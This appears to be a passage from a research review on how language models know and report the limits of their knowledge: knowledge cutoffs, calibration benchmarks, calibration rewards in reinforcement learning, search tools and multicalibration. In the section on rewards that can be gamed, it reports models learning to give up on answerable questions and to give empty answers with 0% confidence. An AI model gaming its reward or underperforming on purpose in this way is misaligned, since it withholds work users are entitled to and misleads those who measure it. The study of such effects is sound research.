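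When researchers asked for the current year directly, the base versions of OLMo 2 gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, with a probability of about 5%. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models always answered 2023. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on the same conversations with every year moved forward by 200, and it answered 2223. A model therefore learns what year to report partly from the examples, and it will presumably keep reporting that year long after its release.

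Putting the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer supplies before the conversation starts, only partly corrects this. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 years with a version of OLMo 2 trained on such prompts. It reported the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its choice of verbs matched that year in only 1.7%. Among nine newer Gemma and Qwen models, the best match was 53%. These results are a reason to check whether a model given today's date will consider that a governor may have left office, but they don't prove that it will fail to, because verb choice isn't a measure of confidence.

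Models are also unreliable when asked for their cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's knowledge of the news remained good until September 2023. September 2021 was the cutoff of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-OSS may have been repeating text by or about earlier models.

### Stated cutoffs and measured boundaries

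The developer's stated cutoff is also an unreliable limit on what the model has seen. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. The date may cover only the pretraining data, and the human judgements used in post-training are collected later, so they can contain newer information. Paleka and colleagues regard only the release date as a strict upper limit, and even that doesn't hold if the developer later adds news to the system prompt.

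A stated cutoff can also be later than the period a model knows well. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the end of the training data and the reliable cutoff. The training text can therefore contain at most a few weeks of writing about that month's events.

LLMLagBench estimates the boundary from a model's answers. It has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and its prompt tells models to write "I don't know" if they don't know the answer. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates when the average score drops sharply. The table also gives the share of questions that each model declined after its last drop.

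| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured drops | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
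| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |

GPT-OSS-120B tried to answer about two thirds of the questions past its knowledge cutoff. If declined questions scored zero, its attempts received only about 14% of the available points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined almost every question.

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less likely to decline to answer, but their results include clear exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which declined 81% of questions past its boundary, and Ministral 8B, which declined 92%. Post-training seems to matter more than size. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, but PLLuM, which other developers made by training Mistral Small further, answered many such questions, and only 8% of its responses past the boundary got full marks.

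A model that declines many questions isn't necessarily identifying the limits of its knowledge. Ministral 8B declined 80% of all questions, including those about events well before its cutoff. Many questions also contain a date, so a model could learn to decline anything about 2025 based on the date alone.

Many models show two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may correspond to separate phases of training. But at least 11 models from nine companies had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have reached the end of a training phase in the same week. It is more likely that the questions became harder then, or that the amount of public text about the news changed.

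A measured knowledge cutoff can also be too early if a model declines questions it could answer. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and it responded that it had no record of one. When they wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that the model may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

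### Event dates and actual recall

Knowing a model's cutoff isn't enough to tell whether it can answer a particular question. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) sorted questions by the date of the event and by whether each model could answer them from memory. One set had 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the stated cutoffs of the five models they tested on it. GPT-5.1 answered 78% of these correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 41%.

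On 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, accuracy ranged from 1.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 10.0% for o4-mini. Not all of the correct answers show knowledge of recent events, because some questions could be answered from older information. One question, from an April 2026 news entry, asked what office Justin Fairfax had held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asked when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date the company had announced years in advance.

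Lai and Huang then gave the models short passages containing a false answer and asked them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. For events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory and 76% of the others. For events after the cutoff, it gave the false answer to 92% of the questions. Web search can supply recent facts, but a model with no memory of an event has little to check the results against.

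### Claims of knowledge about US finance

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FinDendro, the most detailed comparison of models' actual and self-reported knowledge across dates. FinDendro is designed to check financial backtests, which compare a model's "predictions" of past prices with the actual prices and are worthless if the model has memorized those prices.

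FinDendro has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. They cover 12 monthly economic series such as inflation and oil prices, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The researchers used each figure as first published, not as later revised. Each fact produces four prompts:

1. A plain question offers four possible values, or three outcomes for an interest-rate decision.
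2. A recall question offers every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a guess.
3. A prediction question offers the same values, with a claim either to know the outcome already or to be predicting it.
4. A dated prediction adds an instruction to answer as if today were the last day of the month before.

A model could get many of these facts right without remembering them. The option closest to the previous month's value is correct for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over the three outcomes, giving each equal weight. That left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

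| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it claims not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The results don't show that GPT-5 was underconfident, even though its accuracy was about twice the share of facts it claimed to know. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracy covers only the controlled ones. A claim of knowledge also isn't a probability. If GPT-5 chose "I know this value" only when it was at least 90% sure, it would be right not to claim a fact it had a 61% chance of getting right. The Qwen models' claims are harder to defend, because the models were wrong on about 60%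 of the facts they claimed to know.

GPT-5's claims about which facts it knew were somewhat informative. It was 34 points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on the others. When Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period, the gap shrank to 18 points, so about half of the original gap came from the age of the facts.

Self-reported knowledge was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, even within one model. On share prices, it was far below accuracy for all four of the larger models. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time, compared with 5% self-reported knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 49% of the time, compared with 2%. On the economic series, Llama 3.3 70B's self-reported knowledge was too high, at 53% compared with 32% accuracy. The two measures were closest on interest-rate decisions.

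Share prices were harder than average for GPT-5, so the hard–easy effect alone would predict too many claims of knowledge, but there were too few. Perhaps the models have learned that people rarely remember an exact closing price and so seldom claim to. They may also recognise a price among four options that they couldn't produce on their own, which would make "I do not know this value" partly true.

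### Where the claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge and its claims ran out. If B is a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is chance, they set a threshold halfway between the two:

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

The model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above T. For example, if B is 67% and C is 27%, T is 47%, halfway between them. The model's claims of knowledge end when it claims to know about events less than half as often as it did for events from 2015 to 2020.

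| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still included claims of knowledge about events from the next seven quarters. Lowering the threshold to a third of the way up from chance hardly changed that gap, but it widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so GPT-4o's boundary is much less certain.

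The boundary also depends on the kind of fact. In LLMLagBench, Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of the news first dropped in February 2023. Its knowledge of financial figures had ended almost two years earlier, but it kept claiming to know them until the same quarter as the drop in news knowledge. The model may have claimed to know a figure because the period was familiar, much as a model can answer a question because it recognises a name. However, so many models have a drop in February 2023 that the match could be a coincidence.

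The other three models disclaimed nearly all the controlled facts past their boundaries (100% for GPT-5, 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for DeepSeek-V3.2), compared with 78% for Llama. Recency therefore doesn't inevitably produce false claims of knowledge. GPT-5's main error was disclaiming 46% of the facts from before its boundary, even though it answered 75% of the disclaimed ones correctly.

### Answering as of a past date

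Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date reduced its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's claims fell from 63% to 0% and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

Researchers once told GPT-5 that it was 31 December 2020 and asked it to predict Intel's share price at the end of January. It denied knowing the outcome but predicted $55.51, the actual price. The denial isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge, because someone answering as of December 2020 should say that January's price is unknown. But the instruction didn't stop the model from using what it remembered, so a backtest would count its memory as forecasting skill. Training a model to respect a date would have to change its predictions as well as what it says it knows.

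### When recall becomes forecasting

When asked about an event after its knowledge cutoff, a model has to forecast what happened, even if the outcome is already public. Its answers can still be calibrated. With no information about a Federal Reserve decision, for example, it can answer that rates stayed the same and give that a 78% chance, the historical frequency of that outcome.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models, one of them a Claude model, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three gave events too high a probability on average. When a model gave a chance of about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. "Bias towards yes" describes this more precisely than "overconfidence", the paper's term.

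The paper also gives results for 414 questions labeled "clean", presumably because the models couldn't have seen the outcomes. The Claude model's Brier score on these was 0.212. The other two models scored 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. The Metaculus community scored 0.100, so the outcomes were at least partly predictable.

On all 568 questions, the models' scores were much better, between 0.161 and 0.183. If the clean questions are a subset of these, the models' Brier scores on the other 154 must have been about 0.02 or lower, which is close to perfect. People also found those questions easy, scoring about 0.04, but the models had probably seen many of the answers. Mixing the two groups makes the models look like much better forecasters than they were.

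Calibration also depends on the form of the forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while most other models were overconfident. All the models were overconfident when they predicted a date or answered yes or no. Many also favoured particular dates. Llama 3.3's predictions clustered around mid-2025, which could make it look accurate about any event that happened then.

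## Whether a model can be trained to know where its knowledge ends

No developer can give a model every obscure fact or next month's news. A more modest goal is to train the model to report low confidence, or to abstain, when it doesn't have the answer. The case that this can work has four premises:

1. The model carries an internal signal of whether it knows an answer.
2. Training can tie the model's report to that signal.
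3. The tie holds in domains and for dates that the training didn't cover.
4. Later training doesn't undo it.

There is good evidence that training can create the tie, mixed evidence that it transfers, and only indirect evidence on whether it lasts.

In principle, calibration requires less of a model than accuracy does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is harder when knowledge is partial, and a large model probably has partial knowledge of most subjects.

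### Whether there is a signal to report

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early evidence that a model can estimate whether it knows an answer. The researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and found encouraging calibration on a range of tasks. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a relevant source text, as it should if it reflects what the model can answer.

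A model's token probabilities can also help tell its right answers from its wrong ones when its stated confidence does not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. One version, rewarded only for right answers, stated close to 100% confidence in nearly everything. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72.

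That signal disappeared on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, where the same model got only 12% of the questions right, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance. None of the other methods Damani and colleagues tried on SimpleQA scored above 0.60, including separate models trained to predict the original model's errors. The features that recognise familiar names don't solve this problem, because a model can recognise a singer's name without having learned where the singer was born.

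A model can't contain information about a change that happened after its cutoff. At most, it can encode which facts tend to change, and the probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained suggests that models do.

The premise seems true in general but weakest where people most need it. This weakness limits discrimination more than calibration. A model that got 12% of SimpleQA questions right, but couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, could still be calibrated by giving every answer 12% confidence, provided it recognised the type of question.

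### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for accuracy gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for miscalibration. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

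$$E[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability, which earns p² on average. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% earns an average of 0.09, while reporting 90% earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and a deliberately wrong answer can't earn more than 0.

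The model doesn't have to be told p, the probability that its answer is correct. Training only shows whether each answer was right, but over many answers the reward is highest when the model's confidence matches the proportion it gets right. If the model can't distinguish two groups of questions, the best it can do is report their combined accuracy for both.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information it needed. After answering, the model analyzed its reasons for doubt and then stated its confidence. They trained other copies of the model on mathematics problems.

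| Reward | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Calibration improved greatly, with almost no loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved, so the training did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly.

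The written analysis improved calibration only a little. When the researchers prompted the accuracy-trained model to write one, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip it, its ECE was still only 0.09.

Rewarding abstention was less effective. Damani and colleagues trained another version with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong one. When they asked it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. This reward only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

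### Rewards that can be gamed

A developer who is worried about overconfidence might want a heavier penalty for miscalibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how this can backfire. If the penalty is multiplied by k, a model that reports its true chance p earns on average

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,[1 - k(1-p)]$$

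With k = 1 this is p², as before. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Honest confidence is still the best report for any given answer, but a model with a 30% chance of answering correctly earns −0.12 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with each reward on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives the share of questions it got right:

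| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Single calibration penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled calibration penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. But the doubled penalty hardly mattered on ordinary HotpotQA or on an easier mathematics set, even for the hardest problems in that set, of which the model solved only about a third. So a model won't necessarily learn to game a reward, even when the reward can be gamed.

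Some of this gaming looks reasonable. Near the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and which a user may prefer to a 30% guess. But the model also gave up on questions it could have answered. Once it stops attempting hard questions, it gets no more practice at them.

When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for right answers, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its ECE and accuracy were both 0, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that calibration training has worked.

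The single penalty also has a close connection to the rule for abstention. Under that rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that mixing such quizzes over many thresholds gives a reward that can't be gamed. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold, a model that answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t earns

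$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses these same payoffs. Training on that reward is therefore like preparing a model for users with every possible tolerance for error, without knowing which user will ask.

### Domains outside the training

Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a model's trained predictions of what it knew carried over only partly to new tasks and were poorly calibrated there. Reinforcement learning has improved on this without solving it. On six datasets that the HotpotQA-trained models hadn't practised on, average ECE was 0.46 with the reward for accuracy alone and 0.21 with the calibration reward. The average hides large differences:

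| Dataset | Calibration reward: right | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy reward: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

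The model trained for calibration shows a hard–easy effect. Its ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it was 12% accurate, must be mostly overconfidence, and its ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it was 91% accurate, must be mostly underconfidence. If the errors on each set were entirely of that kind, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence would then have risen by only 15 points while accuracy rose by 79, a sensitivity ratio of 0.19. Even the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test had a higher ratio, although their questions differed much less in difficulty.

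Within each dataset, the calibration-trained model's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the accuracy-trained model's confidence did no better than chance on all six (AUROC 0.50). The calibration-trained model therefore learned something about individual answers but little about how hard a whole domain is. Perhaps it learned a general level of confidence suited to HotpotQA and adjusted up or down from there, much as people did after calibration training. Damani and colleagues suggest training on more varied data, which would be a good test of this explanation.

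In one of their SimpleQA examples, the model was asked who received an oceanography prize in 2018. It invented a name, remarked that this person wasn't well known in the field, and gave 25% confidence. The accuracy-trained model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. 25% is a big improvement, but it is still far too high for an invented name.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also found that calibration was somewhat worse outside the training domain. After they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same calibration reward, its ECE was 0.16 on mathematics and 0.22 on other subjects. But with the older Qwen2.5-7B, calibration was no worse on the other subjects.

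In their own method, the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The method penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right. This cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on other subjects to 0.17.

Part of that gain may come from a general push towards lower confidence. If both extra penalties have full weight and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model reports 40% confidence. This incentive to understate confidence helps where models are overconfident but would do harm on easy questions. Discrimination also improved, but only from 0.66 to 0.69.

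Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding each answer in isolation overlooks users' need to pick out the most reliable answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and never assigns a higher confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can select a group of answers with a 5% error rate.

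The method pools several hundred answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error rates, it finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the share of wrong answers above the threshold stays within that rate. An answer earns a reward if it is right and above the threshold, or wrong and below it. Further rewards encourage the model to vary its confidence scores instead of repeating 0.8 and 0.9.

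They measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate to 5%. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, this share rose from 12.3% with the earlier calibration reward to 23.6%, averaged over the same six unseen datasets. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 56.2% to 58.0%. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, also trained on HotpotQA, the share on unseen datasets fell from 7.8% to 5.0% at a 5% error rate but rose from 14.1% to 18.5% at a 10% error rate.

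These gains are in ranking answers, which transfers more easily than calibration. The measure also uses the best threshold for each test, chosen after the answers have been marked. Someone using the model in a new field would need marked questions from that field to find out whether a 5% error rate required a threshold of 80% or 97%.

### Dates after the training

There is a more basic objection to expecting calibration to transfer to later dates. Developers need to check whether each answer was right to compute a calibration reward, and during training they can't check answers about events that haven't happened yet. They can use events from the months between the end of the pretraining text and the end of post-training, but people may keep using the model for years after that.

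One approach is to simulate an earlier cutoff. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask models to answer using only what anyone could have known by a given date. For example, a description of Twitter as of May 2015 shouldn't mention that Elon Musk later bought it. They count an answer as a leak if it gives the outcome of an event after that date.

Their training method, temporal critique, gives the model a question, a date and a candidate answer. The model learns to explain whether the answer uses information from after that date, and then to give a verdict. It isn't shown correct answers to copy. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations. The researchers set the date 1, 14 or 30 days before each event and varied the wording and position of the instruction.

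| Model | Leaks on questions about single events |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to copy correct answers | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temporal critique | 0.8% |

The method transferred well to instructions that were worded or placed differently, where leaks stayed below 5%. It helped less with longer, encyclopaedia-style answers, where the share of claims from after the date fell from 21.8% to 14.0%, about the same as for the three larger models.

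The drop to 0.8% is impressive but a little hard to interpret, because any correct answer counts as a leak, even if it was a good forecast. A model that refused every question would score perfectly. The trained model almost never named the real outcome, so it may have learned to avoid giving specific answers.

More importantly, the model in the simulation has learned the later fact and must not use it, whereas a model at a real cutoff hasn't learned the fact and must notice that something may be missing. Temporal critique trains a model to compare dates, which it could use to check whether any event happened after its own training text ended. It doesn't train the model to recognize that an old fact it recalls clearly, such as the name of a governor who has since left office, may be out of date.

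A closer simulation would use a model whose training text stops early. Researchers could pretrain a small model on text up to 2020, train its confidence on questions about 2021 and 2022, and test it on 2023. They would have the answers to all the questions, but the model would not have seen the facts in pretraining.

The other reply is that a model can follow a rule about dates without feedback on the new facts. If it has today's date and its knowledge cutoff, it can decline questions about later events and lower its confidence in facts that tend to change. It can learn how often such facts change from past examples. Training text covering fifty years of football coaches provides plenty of evidence about how long they keep their jobs, even if it doesn't mention a team's current coach.

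Such rules look feasible because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash already reliably declined questions about later news. But a rule has to reflect where the model's knowledge ends, and Llama 3.3 70B's ended much earlier for financial figures than for news. Many questions also give no date. Someone who asks who runs a company may not realise that the answer has changed, so the model has to recognise without prompting that its answer could be out of date.

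### Whether later training undoes it

Developers train a model in several stages, and a later stage could weaken the calibration that an earlier one produced. Reinforcement learning for accuracy seems the most likely stage to do this, but its effect varies a lot. In Lee and Lee's experiments, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics for accuracy alone raised its ECE on other subjects from 0.34 to 0.48. Damani and colleagues trained the same model on HotpotQA, and its ECE on unseen datasets barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a rise in confident errors, which also shows that post-training can harm calibration.

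These experiments show that later training can damage calibration, but not how well calibration learned through training would survive, because none of them started with a model that had been trained to be calibrated. Researchers could test this directly by training a model with the calibration reward, then training it for accuracy, and measuring its ECE after each stage.

Rewarding only right answers may pose different risks for stated confidence and for abstention. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does not directly encourage overconfidence or prevent it. Abstaining earns 0, so training rewards the model for guessing instead of saying "I don't know."

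In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong grading has the same effect even when it isn't part of training. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models. If those benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", the versions that guess will tend to be chosen. The vast majority of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used this kind of grading. They therefore doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination will help while the main scores still reward guessing.

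Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

One proposed solution is to state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can be as cautious as the scoring requires. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, the cautious GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy on SimpleQA. It had been withholding some answers it knew, and a change in instructions was enough to make it give them.

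Developers can resist the pressure to train models that guess. Some current benchmarks penalise errors, and Gemini 4 Argon is a leading model that often abstains. Developers can also keep the calibration reward during later reinforcement learning, since it reduces accuracy only slightly.

Later training can also disrupt how a model reports its knowledge while leaving most of the knowledge intact. One model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics got 43.8% right on other subjects, compared with 50.9% for a similar model. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%. Trained calibration might fail in the same shallow way, and if so, it would be fairly easy to repair.

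### Search tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that can look things up still needs to be taught where its memory ends. Qwen2.5 3B answered factual questions from memory, with a search tool, and with a search tool after reinforcement learning in how to use it. The paper compared the model's confidence across these three conditions on the questions it got wrong in all of them.

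| | Natural Questions: right | Confidence when wrong | HotpotQA: right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 15.5% | 88% | 18.7% | 86% |
| With search | 34.3% | 90% | 22.4% | 91% |
| With search and training | 43.1% | 95% | 27.4% | 97% |

Search nearly tripled the model's accuracy on Natural Questions but made it more confident in its remaining wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues conclude that search causes severe overconfidence. But if the model's confidence in wrong answers roughly matches its overall confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy in their Natural Questions results shrank from about 72 points to 52. Search would then have made the model less overconfident on average, while giving users less warning of each mistake.

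A tool for running code had the opposite effect on confidence. On a set of mathematics problems, the model's confidence in its wrong answers fell from 97% to 89% with the tool and training, while its accuracy rose from 63% to 77%. Xuan and colleagues think the tools' effects differ because running code gives definite feedback, whereas search results are noisy and ambiguous. This is plausible, but they tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so the kind of question could also explain the difference.

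Calibration rewards also help models that search. Xuan and colleagues trained three small models to search, rewarding both accuracy and calibration. Compared with ordinary search training, this reduced expected calibration error by up to 68%. It also raised AUROC by up to 17%, so the models became somewhat better at identifying their errors.

A model that can search still has a knowledge boundary, which depends on the sources it searches. The tool in these training experiments searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so a question about a current governor could return a page that was years out of date, with no sign of this on the page. A live web search covers more recent information but may return sources that are wrong. The model then has to judge whether a page is current and reliable, which GPT-5.1 mostly failed to do when Lai and Huang gave it false passages about recent events.

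A model also has to decide when to search. If it feels sure that it remembers the governor's name, it may never look.

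## How to test calibration by domain and by date

A developer can't judge from a single overall figure whether calibration training has worked, because overconfidence in one domain can cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in each of two domains and gives 80% confidence every time. It gets 90% right in the first domain and 70% in the second. All 1,000 answers fall into one confidence group with 80% accuracy, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the ECE within each domain is 10 percentage points.

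The same thing happens inside a single domain. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example in which a separate predictor scored answers from the model Qwen3-8B. The predictor gave 87 of the answers about computer security a 70–80% chance of being right. Its average confidence in them was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right, which looks like good calibration. But in 34 of those answers, the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options. Average confidence was about 76% both for those 34 and for the other 53, yet only half of the 34 were right, compared with 90.6% of the 53.

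### Calibration within every group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list. The researchers were concerned with fairness. A lender's model could be calibrated for a poor community by predicting the community's average chance of repaying a loan for every member, which would hurt the members most likely to repay.

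Write f(x) for the confidence in the answer to question x, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right. A model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group S on the list and every confidence v,

$$\bigl|\Pr(y = 1 \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in S) - v\bigr| \le \alpha$$

The formal definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group, since some confidence values are too rare to check. Groups may overlap, so a question about a 2026 ruling on drug patents can count as law, medicine and recent events, and calibration has to hold in all three. It doesn't have to hold for recent law unless the tester lists recent law as its own group.

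The groups have to be large, because if every question were its own group, only a perfect predictor would pass. In a simple version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data. Adding groups therefore requires fewer additional examples than making them smaller.

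Testers must also be able to identify a group before they know the outcome. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecaster greatly overstated the chance of rain on her city's two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

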